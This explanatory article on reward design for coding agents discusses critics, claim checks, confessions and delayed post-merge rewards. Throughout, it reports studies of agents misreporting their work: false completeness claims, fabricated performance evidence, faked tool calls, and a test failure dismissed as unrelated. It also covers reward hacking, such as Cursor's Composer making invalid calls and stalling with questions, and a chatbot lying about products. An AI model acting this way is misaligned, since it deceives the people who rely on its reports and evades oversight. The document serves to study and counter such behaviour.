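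Critics did worse on wrong programs that passed 70–90% of their tests, with the largest critic dropping 21 points. This weakness is worrying in a reward because an agent trained against tests will mostly produce near misses once it stops making obvious mistakes. The evaluation also used a fixed set of altered programs rather than programs written by an agent trained against the critic.

Requiring the critic to reproduce a failure limits the effect of persuasion. A reassuring comment cannot make a counterexample stop working, but it may lead the critic to stop looking early and accept the patch. Code that is slow to build or hard to follow could have the same effect by using up the critic's time. Arbiter had up to 30 minutes and 30 tool calls per program, and in one training run the share of attempts it failed to finish rose from 13.6% to 26.6% as its responses grew longer. A training system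 should therefore treat an unfinished review as missing, never as an approval.

Such reviews are affordable if the critic is small. Deng and colleagues estimate that Arbiter's output costs $0.0045 per program, so a training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each would cost about $2.30. The same step would cost nearly $580 with Claude Opus 4.8, which broke 75.7% of the incorrect programs. Neither figure includes the cost of input tokens or of the machines that run the code.

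### Relying on a clean report

When a critic finds nothing, a human reviewer may take this as proof that the patch is safe and read it less carefully. In her talk, Trębacz says OpenAI has begun to see people rely on its AI reviewer in this way, though she doesn't think the problem is prominent yet. OpenAI tracks how many bugs still get through, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged PRs now need follow-up fixes. This is encouraging, but improvements in the coding models over the same period could also explain the decline.

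Over-reliance on the critic matters more in training than in everyday review. If the reviewer approves whatever the critic leaves unflagged, the critic's verdict has become the reward, even though a person still gives the approval. The designer can measure over-reliance by taking incorrect patches that the critic failed to break and showing them to some reviewers with its clean report and to others without it. The difference in approval rates is the effect of the report. It may help if the critic lists the inputs it tried and the code it never ran, so that the reviewer knows where to look.

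### Fixes that break correct code

Many training setups let the agent revise its patch after criticism and then reward the final version. Revision can turn a correct patch into an incorrect one, even when the criticism is reasonable. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. Imbue took 15 patches that passed all their tests and sent them through review. The reviewer raised issues in eight, mostly asking for more tests, and the third agent broke one of the eight while addressing the comments.

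In another case, a fix for colour values was correct and the reviewer asked only for new tests. The fixing agent, a version of Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which Imbue calls overreach. An existing test then failed, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its change.

Longer reviews made overreach worse. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it saw the full comments and 19 when it saw only a summary. On one task, the agent changed four lines of source code after seeing a summary, and the score stayed the same. After seeing the full comments, it rewrote 113 lines across eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8. The stronger Claude Opus changed about ten lines with either version.

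Imbue's reviews helped on some tasks, but the average score across the whole pipeline didn't change significantly. One broken patch in 15 is too small a sample for a reliable rate. If that rate held in the running example, the agent would break 4 of its 60 correct patches, so criticism would have to lead it to fix more than 4 of the 40 incorrect ones to raise the number of correct patches.

Imbue found that any instruction letting the fixing agent skip comments it wasn't confident about eliminated Sonnet's worst regressions. A reward can also be designed to let the agent skip comments. The system can run the hidden tests before and after each revision, penalise the agent for breaking a patch that had passed, and give it full credit for leaving a correct patch alone. If the reward instead depends on how many comments the agent addresses, the agent will learn to change code whenever a critic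 comments.

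## Penalising claims that cannot be checked

A critic looks for faults in a patch, but the agent's description of the patch can also persuade a reviewer. The agent may write that "all tests pass", that a function is now "twice as fast", or that there is "no change in behaviour". A reviewer can't verify these claims by reading the diff, and a busy one may simply believe them. A designer can let the reviewer read the description rather than hide it, have the training system check its claims, and lower the reward for claims that are false or unsupported by evidence.

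### From a sentence to a penalty

First, a model splits the description into claims that can each be true or false. "I fixed the parser and all tests pass" contains two. For each claim, the system looks for evidence in the log of the agent's commands and their output, and reruns the code where the log isn't enough. It then labels the claim confirmed, contradicted or uncheckable. The reward becomes

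r = V − c·K − u·U

where V is the reviewer's score, K and U are the numbers of contradicted and uncheckable claims, and c and u are the penalties for each.

| Claim | Check | Contradicted if | Uncheckable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Find a full test run after the last edit, or start a new one | A test fails | The tests need a service the system can't reach |
| "No change in behaviour" | Run the old and new code on the same inputs | The outputs differ on a valid input | Nobody has defined which inputs are valid |
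| "Twice as fast" | Time the old and new code on the same workload | The speed-up is clearly below two | The description names no workload |

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Merged, Not Measured* how much work it can take to check a claim about speed. They rebuilt 30 merged PRs in which agents had tried to make software faster, and ran the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes, alternating between the versions. A fix passed only if the new code was at least 5% faster, the difference was statistically significant, and the result was compatible with any figure the PR gave. The result can depend heavily on the workload. One PR replaced a linear search with a binary search, and the new code was 9% slower on the four keys in the PR's own test but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys.

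A claim that behaviour is unchanged is even harder to check, because one differing output disproves it but matching outputs can't prove it, however many there are. The system can only record which inputs it tried. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways missing from the descriptions.

Many claims can be checked using only the log of the agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares an agent's report with that log. The detector is GPT-6 Astra, given a list of common kinds of false claim. On 2,356 claims from real sessions, it flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful ones and 2.2% of the faithful ones. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged 59.7% and 4.2%. In one case,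 the detector flagged a report of "infinite scroll" because the agent had built a "Load more" button. The same team wrote the list and labelled the claims, so the detector might agree less well with another team's labels.

### How often claims fail a check

Of the 30 merged fixes in Qi and colleagues' study, 18 improved performance on the largest workload, three others improved it by less than the PR claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or ran slower. The PR's own tests ran on the unfixed code in 28 cases and passed in 17, so in those 17 "all tests pass" could be true without being evidence of a speed-up. Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could rebuild and time in isolation, which favours small changes, so the true failure rate may be lower than nine in 30.

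Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports that agents wrote during ordinary development work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They count a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or doesn't fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated success, often alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after pushing the result to the wrong repository.

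Gong and colleagues found a lower rate, 1.7%, in public PRs, but they counted only serious mismatches with the diff. Even by this measure, the rate was 8.7% for Copilot, compared with 0.4% for Devin.

Agents seem most likely to overstate their work when the work is tedious. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and checked which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The team designed the tasks to make thorough reading laborious, so these rates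 don't apply to coding in general.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, saw something similar in business software. Their agent, which ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote code to handle orders and staff requests, and it "almost always reported success" whether or not the result was right. They did not measure how often this happened in their 20 scenarios, none of which involved a PR. Their explanation, which could also apply to patches, is that violating a business rule produces no error message, unlike faulty code, so an agent may take code that runs as a sign that the task is done.

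*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. Each configuration had 12 runs. Most never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the two worst did so twice. These jobs were much smaller than Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, so a designer should measure the rate on the training tasks before choosing a penalty.

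### The price of a false claim

Suppose a false claim adds 0.15 to the chance of approval, and approval is worth 1. The system audits the claim with probability q and charges c if it catches the agent. The false claim stops paying once

q·c > 0.15

If the system audits 10% of claims, c must exceed 1.5, which is more than the approval itself is worth.

Qi and colleagues found no link between claims or measurements and acceptance once they compared PRs by the same agent, so human maintainers may give claims little weight. Model reviewers seem easier to sway, since merely adding a comment that claimed the code was correct raised false approvals in Moon and colleagues' experiment. As an illustration, if false claims account for 15 percentage points of the running example's 50% false approval rate, deterring them lowers the rate to 35%. Repairing a faulty patch then adds 0.55 to the expected reward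 instead of 0.4.

If the checker catches only a share d of false claims, the condition becomes q·d·c > 0.15. If it also flags a share e of true claims, each true claim lowers the agent's reward by q·e·c on average. The table uses the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for the detector and for the same model with the one-line request.

| Checker | False claims caught (d) | True claims flagged (e) | Penalty needed with 10% audits | Average cost of a true claim |
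|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 0 |
| Detector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 1.72 | 0.004 |
| One-line request | 59.7% | 4.2% | 2.51 | 0.010 |

An average penalty of 0.004 is small, but it applies to every claim. The reports in Yang and colleagues' test contained about six claims each, so an audit of an entirely honest report would flag at least one claim about 13% of the time. If the designer keeps c at the minimum that deters false claims, only a better checker reduces the average penalty on a true claim. Auditing more often doesn't reduce it, because the lower c offsets the higher q.

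Wrong flags also become a larger share of all flags as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues' results imply that about a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful, and 91% of the detector's flags were right. If training reduced unfaithful claims to 1% and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 28% of its flags would be right. Most penalties would then fall on faithful claims, which would teach the policy to make fewer of them. One safeguard is to rerun the code before applying the full penalty.

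The detector's catch rate will probably fall once a policy trains against it. If it catches a type of claim only 20% of the time, c would have to exceed 7.5.

Very large penalties have another problem in the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight attempts would all earn 1, but the system catches a false claim in one of them and subtracts c. After the division, that attempt's weight is −2.65 whether c is 1.5 or 15. A larger penalty therefore can't make up for rare audits. The designer can drop the division or audit more often.

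Audits can be frequent where the log is enough to check a claim, since a model can read every log. Reruns must be limited because they take more time. Qi and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per fix when they reran rejected PRs. If every rerun took that long, rerunning all 512 attempts in a training step of 64 tasks would take 256 hours of container time, while rerunning a random tenth would take about 26.

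The penalty should apply only to the description's words, like the separate reward for accurate descriptions. Otherwise the policy may avoid work to escape penalties, as Cursor's model did.

### Why an uncheckable claim should cost less

An uncheckable claim may be true and useful, whereas a contradicted claim is false or at least has evidence against it. For example, "I kept the old function because outside users may call it" is worth telling a reviewer even if no log can confirm it. If the reward penalised such claims as heavily as false reports of test results, the policy would learn to leave out its reasons.

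However, uncheckable claims must be penalised if they persuade. A policy that loses reward for writing "twice as fast" can write "noticeably faster" and keep some of the benefit. The penalty u only needs to cancel that benefit. The system can often detect from the text alone that a claim names no workload or test, so it can apply u every time. If "noticeably faster" adds 0.05 to the chance of approval, a u slightly above 0.05 is enough. The penalty for a contradicted claim has to be much larger because the system finds false claims only when it audits them.

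The designer can avoid even this small penalty by marking such claims "unverified" before the reviewer reads them. If the reviewer then ignores them, the claims no longer earn any reward. It's worth testing this by comparing approval rates with and without the marked claims.

Sometimes the evidence is missing because the system didn't record it. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 disputed claims because the available records didn't establish the state of the work. Penalising these claims would punish the agent for gaps in the logging. They also didn't treat the absence of a test as proof that a claim was unfaithful. A fair rule would apply u only if the agent could have produced evidence and didn't.

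### Training a model to report its own failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty directly. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses nothing by admitting it. The OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the original reward.

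OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, hallucinate or break instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. The post's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. The post gives no separate result for code. In its worked example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote false word counts into the text and then admitted that it had missed the target.

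The experiment most relevant to review rewards used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, even though the judge was just as easy to fool there. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. That may be less true for a coding agent that can produce its own evidence.

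OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Most of the missed cases occurred because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that has misunderstood a bug doesn't know its patch is wrong, so it can't confess that. Confessions should work better for things the agent knows it did, such as skipping a test or hard-coding a result. A designer could use confessions collected during training to find weak tests, but penalising an attempt for what its confession reveals would teach the agent to stop confessing.

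OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, which the company attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in their study came out after that work, but they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 45%. These results suggest that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a task is unfinished. They don't test the training method itself, because the models were different and the tasks were possible.

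### Ways round the penalty

The easiest way to avoid a penalty for false claims is to say nothing. In Smyth and colleagues' study, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but didn't mention the gap in 54. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25, the highest rate of admission of any model. A penalty on false statements alone would favour Grok. Asking agents to disclose gaps isn't enough, since the study's prompts already asked them to explain the scope of their review. The remedy is a form with required fields, such as which tests ran, which failed and which parts of the request remain undone. The system checks the answers against the log and treats a blank field as a failure to report.

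A policy can also make true claims that don't bear on the task. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents a series of changes to make to a program in stages. The agent's own tests passed on the last run in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. An agent that reports "my tests pass" is then telling the truth, but the reviewer learns almost nothing about whether the code is correct. Running the agent's tests with and without the patch, as Mohsin and colleagues did, identifies tests that pass either way and so don't show that the patch works. The system should also request evidence for each requirement in the task.

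If the reward depends on the share of claims that the system confirms, a policy can raise its reward by adding trivial claims. One false claim is 25% of four claims but 5% of 20. Subtracting the full penalty for each contradicted claim prevents this dilution. A bonus for each confirmed claim would bring the problem back unless the designer caps the bonus.

An agent that needs evidence may produce evidence to fit the claim. One PR in Qi and colleagues' sample added a performance test with a limit of 100 milliseconds for code that had taken about 41 microseconds before the fix. The test would still pass if the code became 2,000 times slower. In another PR, the "before" and "after" measurements came from the same version of the code. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that agents with access to the tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, while the library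 the user had requested was unused or missing. The system should choose the workload itself and run it on the code that users will call.

Logs can be false too. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and the agents had expected a scorer to read those transcripts. A system outside the agent's container should therefore record the commands and their output.

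Finally, a careless penalty can suppress useful doubt or reward empty caution. If the system penalises "this may be slow on large files" as an uncheckable claim, the policy will stop giving such warnings. But exempting every cautious sentence creates a loophole. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts a run as claiming success only if the final message contains no hedge. This rule agreed with the study's labels in 18 of 20 cases, so it works for measurement. If it were used as a penalty, the policy would learn to add "should" to every false claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and wrote that it "should start normally", but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

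### Paying for claims that can fail

A designer can also reward an agent for making a claim that the system is able to refute. Suppose a specific claim earns a bonus b if a rerun confirms it and costs c if the rerun contradicts it, and the system checks every such claim. An agent that gives the claim a probability p of being right gains by making it only if

p > c / (b + c)

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the agent should make the claim only if it is at least 90% sure. If the claim also raises the chance of approval by 0.15, the threshold falls to 75%, and c has to rise to 2.4 to bring it back to 90%.

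To qualify for the bonus, the claim should name a command, a workload and an expected result. A PR by Devin in Qi and colleagues' data comes close. Devin claimed that the time to process hundreds of date ranges had dropped from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test with up to 2,000 ranges and a 2-second limit. The test would fail if the code went back to the old method, but it would still pass if most of the speedup were lost. Nobody on the PR reported rerunning the measurement before the merge, 1.1 hours after submission. A training system could rerun the measurement automatically.

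For claims that the agent isn't sure of, the reward can depend on how well it states its uncertainty. The agent gives a probability s that its patch will pass the hidden tests, and receives

1 − (s − o)²

where o is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. This is a form of the Brier score, which forecasters use because the honest answer has the highest expected value. If the agent's patches of this sort pass 70% of the time, saying 70% earns 0.79 on average and saying 100% earns 0.70. Doubt then brings a reward when it is justified, and adding "should" to everything does not.

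This incentive weakens if the reviewer sees the agent's stated confidence. Suppose moving from 0% to 100% confidence adds 0.15 to the chance of approval. If the system tests every patch, the agent does best by overstating its confidence by 7.5 percentage points. If it tests only a tenth of them, the best overstatement is 75 points, so an agent whose patch has a 70% chance of passing would claim to be certain. The system should either withhold the stated confidence until the reviewer has given a verdict or run the hidden tests on every patch. It should also apply this score only to the words that state the probability. Otherwise, a policy could submit an empty patch, predict that it will fail, and receive the full score for an accurate prediction.

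## Rewards that wait for what happens after merge

Tests, critics and claim checks all judge a patch before anyone has used it. Some faults only appear later, when a rare input arrives or another programmer tries to extend the code. A designer can hold back part of the reward until after merge and base it on whether maintainers revert the code, have to fix it, trace an incident to it or leave it alone. A persuasive description can't stop faulty code from crashing later, but these outcomes take time to appear, and maintainers change code for many reasons besides faults.

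### Foresight and hindsight

A reviewer who approves a patch is predicting how it will behave, and the agent can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking evaluators for a verdict only after they have seen an outcome, which may be a simulated one. (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) Their argument compares two averages of U, the benefit that a person eventually gets:

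foresight value = average of U when s is drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U when s is drawn from P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a patch works, and z is the person's state of mind after reading the AI's output. The belief b depends on z, so a policy can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. P comes from a model of the world that doesn't take the output as input. The output can still affect what the person does next, but not how well that choice turns out.

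Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement had a utility of −1, buying nothing had a utility of 0, and a suitable purchase had a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model played the customer and rated the chatbot, either straight after the conversation or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

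When the team trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, the model's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The outcomes didn't have to be simulated very accurately, since utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated them.

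A study with 200 people gave similar results for Llama 3 8B. They rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the rating for immediate training fell to 2.65, while the rating for hindsight training was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for immediate training and 23% for hindsight training.

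None of these experiments involved code, and three differences make the result hard to transfer. First, the customer's requirement was a single fact that the experiment could reveal immediately, whereas a fault in a patch may stay hidden for months. Second, the simulator could ignore the conversation because it had a table of true product features. No such table exists for a patch, so a model that predicts the patch's future has to read the code, where comments and names may mislead it. Third, the chatbot's work ended with the purchase, but a coding agent may keep working in the repository and influence what happens to its earlier patches.

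### Follow-up fixes as a label

A reward based on real outcomes needs a label for each patch, and the most direct label is a later fix. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such fixes to PRs written by five coding agents and merged into popular open-source projects. Their first, simple rule linked a PR to any bug-fix PR merged in the next 30 days that changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs. It flagged 22.9% of 4,505 agent PRs.

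Claude Opus 4.8 then read each linked pair and judged whether the later PR fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agent PRs had a verified fix, so the simple rule was wrong about four times in five. A person spot-checked 60 of the verified fixes and confirmed 54. In the same repositories and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

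The 4.5% is probably an understatement, because the method misses fixes made in other files, after 30 days or inside feature PRs. In the running example, once the policy has learned to persuade, 20 of the 74 approved patches (27%) are incorrect. If 27% of these PRs were also incorrect, at most about 17% of the incorrect ones would have had a verified fix within a month, and a reward based on those fixes would miss the rest. Nobody knows the real share, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't test which merged patches were correct.

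### Surviving lines as a label

Another option is to reward code for surviving unchanged. This produces far more labels, but programmers also change correct code to add features or tidy it up. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories over about a year. It compared hazard rates, which measure how likely a line is to be changed at a given moment if it has survived until then. The rate for agents' lines was 1.11 times the rate for human lines, but the confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.45, so the data are consistent with no difference.

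The reasons for the changes did differ. The rate of corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 46% higher for agents' lines than for human lines, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 108%. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The rate of reverts alone did not differ significantly, with an interval from about half the human rate to 3.5 times as high. A revert is a clearer sign of trouble than an edit, but there may be too few reverts to train on.

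Overall survival is therefore a poor proxy for correctness, since it barely differed here even though the rate of bug fixes did. Most changes to a line don't indicate whether it was correct. A reward should count corrective changes instead, which requires a person or a program to determine why each commit was made.

### How measurement decides the result

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much results depend on such decisions. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged PRs in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line through later commits and whether to compare code only within the same repository. Code from a group of agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub's Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the direction of this result was fairly stable across the analyses.

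For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on how the data were analyzed. When each line counted as an independent observation, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across repositories found that programmers changed Devin's lines sooner than human lines. Only three did when the error estimates allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, and shuffling the PRs' authorship labels produced about as many such results by chance. Comparisons within repositories found no difference.

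A single commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so the fates of those lines aren't independent. In one comparison, treating Devin's lines as independent made the confidence interval about 50 times too narrow. A training system that added up rewards line by line would make a similar mistake, since one large rewrite would dominate the update. It's safer to give each patch a single outcome, however many lines it contains.

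Errors in tracking lines after merge would become errors in the reward. Rahman and colleagues checked three tracking methods by hand on about 300 lines. When the method that follows a line through moves and renames reported a change, it was right 98.7% of the time. The method that looks at the same line number later was right 35.9% of the time, because inserting a line near the top of a file shifts everything below it, so a patch could lose reward when someone adds an import.

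Deciding why a line changed is just as error-prone. Rules that search commit messages for keywords agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while three language models agreed with them much more closely (0.69 to 0.72). In one version of the team's earlier analysis, the keyword "auth", meant to find preventive work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they too found no significant difference in overall survival, but the result for corrective maintenance depended on the classifier.

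These studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as human code on average. To design a reward, we need to know how often incorrect patches are followed by a fix and how often correct ones are. None of these studies measured either rate.

### How long to wait

A patch that nobody has fixed yet may still need a fix later. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, because the record ends before the event occurs. Suppose maintainers merge 100 patches and fix ten in the first month. Of the other 90, 50 are only a month old. The remaining 40 have a second month on record, and four of them need a fix in that month. A simple count gives 14 fixes per 100 patches. The Kaplan–Meier estimator instead multiplies the survival rates for each month, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 19 fixes per 100 within two months.

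Agents' lines had no survival advantage over human lines in Xia and Miller's hazard rates, which account for the lines' age and compare code within repositories. A larger share of agents' lines were unchanged at the end of the study (75.8%, compared with 65.6% of human lines), but agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

Whether agents' or human code looks better can depend on whether the window is one month or five. Rahman and colleagues found that 30 days after the merge, about 88.5% of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 90.4% of human lines. The order reversed after roughly 45 to 60 days, and by the end of the study 78–80% of agents' lines and 75% of human lines were unchanged. The overall differences weren't significant.

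Liang and colleagues bound the error from a short measurement window. If each day's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous day's, stopping after N days can misstate the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.98, that limit is 53% of the largest possible difference after 30 days and about 3% after 180. But a bug that corrupts data after a year would count for almost nothing, because the discount makes late harm unimportant by assumption.

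Many fixes come early, which favors shorter windows. Half of the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted within 30 days arrived in the first week.

### What a follow-up fix should cost

In the running example, an approval gives a reward of 1. Suppose that 40% of merged incorrect patches and 5% of merged correct ones are followed by a fix within the window, and that each fix subtracts a penalty m from the agent's reward. An approved incorrect patch then receives 1 − 0.4m on average, which is zero when m = 2.5. The same penalty lowers the average reward for an approved correct patch by 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, to 0.875.

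Under this reward, raising the false approval rate from 30% to 50% no longer raises the mean reward, which stays at 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.47. Repairing a faulty patch adds 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.79 to the expected reward, regardless of the false approval rate. With review alone, the same repair added only 0.4 once the policy had learned to persuade.

In general, if h is the share of incorrect patches that get a fix and k is the share of correct patches that do, the penalty has to be 1/h, which lowers the reward for a correct patch by k/h on average. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

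| Case | Incorrect patches with a fix (h) | Correct patches with a fix (k) | Penalty needed | Average cost to a correct patch | Gain from repairing a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.79 |
| Shorter window, half the fixes | 20% | 2.5% | 5.0 | 0.125 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated fixes also counted | 51% | 22% | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Policy learns to hide faults | 10% | 5% | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

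A shorter window doesn't increase the overall penalty on correct patches if both rates fall in proportion, but individual penalties become rarer and larger, so the agent needs more examples to learn from them. Attributing fixes carelessly does more harm than shortening the window. The third case assumes that 18% of all patches are followed by an unrelated fix to the same file, which is close to the share that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' simple rule flagged without a verified fix. So it is probably worth the expense to verify each fix with a model.

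Hidden faults are the hardest case, because a designer may not notice that h has fallen. If h drops to 10% and the penalty stays at 2.5, an approved but incorrect patch still earns 0.75. Learning to persuade then adds 0.06 to the mean reward, three-quarters of what it would add without a penalty. Measuring h requires hidden tests or an expert audit of merged patches, including those that nobody has complained about.

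### Timing at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a widely used code editor, already trains its model on what users do after the model edits their code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current Composer model, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, this training increased the share of edits that persisted in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

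The short cycle keeps training close to on-policy, meaning that the model being updated is the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so their feedback fits into the cycle. A 30-day window is too long to fit, because Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by the time the outcomes arrived.

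To correct for old data, algorithms can weight each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. These ratios become extreme for long outputs. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than before, the ratio for the whole attempt is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Clipping the ratios keeps the update stable but discards much of the training signal from the outcome.

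Real outcomes also don't suit GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent writes 16 fixes for the same bug, the project can merge only one, so the other 15 have no post-merge outcome. The designer needs another point of comparison, such as the predicted reward for an average patch in that repository.

Composer learned two ways to get around Cursor's reward. One exploited the system's original rule of discarding any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures wouldn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. A system that drops patches with missing outcomes could create the same problem if the policy can affect which outcomes go missing.

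In the other, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how many the model asked, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

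Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for faults that users notice within the hour. Their post doesn't say how long an edit must last to count as persistent, and it doesn't describe training on reverts or defects that appear weeks later. The studies of follow-up fixes and surviving lines only observed merged code, so they can't show what such training would do.

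### Four ways to use a late outcome

The simplest design waits a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and then gives each patch its full reward. Every patch gets the same amount of time, so censoring causes no bias within that period. But all the data are then at least a month old, so this design may suit occasional large training runs better than a continuous loop like Cursor's.

A designer can instead give a provisional reward and correct it later. In the worked example, about 14% of the approved patches would eventually draw a fix, so the system could deduct the expected penalty from the start and give each approved patch 0.64. If half of the fixes come in the first week, the reward for a patch that has gone that long without one should rise to 0.81. At the end of the window, the reward becomes 1, or −1.5 if a fix has arrived. Until these corrections arrive, however, a patch approved because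 of a persuasive falsehood earns as much as a correct one, and each correction is an update based on old data.

To tell patches apart sooner, the designer can train a reward model on past outcomes to predict from a new patch's code how likely it is to need a fix. The training data can include years of patches written by people. However, prediction seems difficult. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model that predicted later changes to agents' code with an AUC of only 0.671, and it predicted changes of any kind rather than faults. They also found that, within a repository, a PR with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. The number of commits would be a dangerous input for a reward model, because the policy could combine its commits into one.

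The policy can still learn to exploit a reward model fitted to outcomes. But because the model's training labels come from what happened to the code after merge, it may learn to give lower scores to the kinds of patch that have misled human reviewers. The designer should withhold the patch description from the model and refit it as new outcomes arrive.

Some faults can be found without a long wait. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a static analysis tool on 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs by agents. Nearly half of the bugs it flagged as new were function calls with the wrong number of arguments. A check before the merge could catch these, so the delayed reward could be kept for faults that faster checks can't find.

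### Replaying the future

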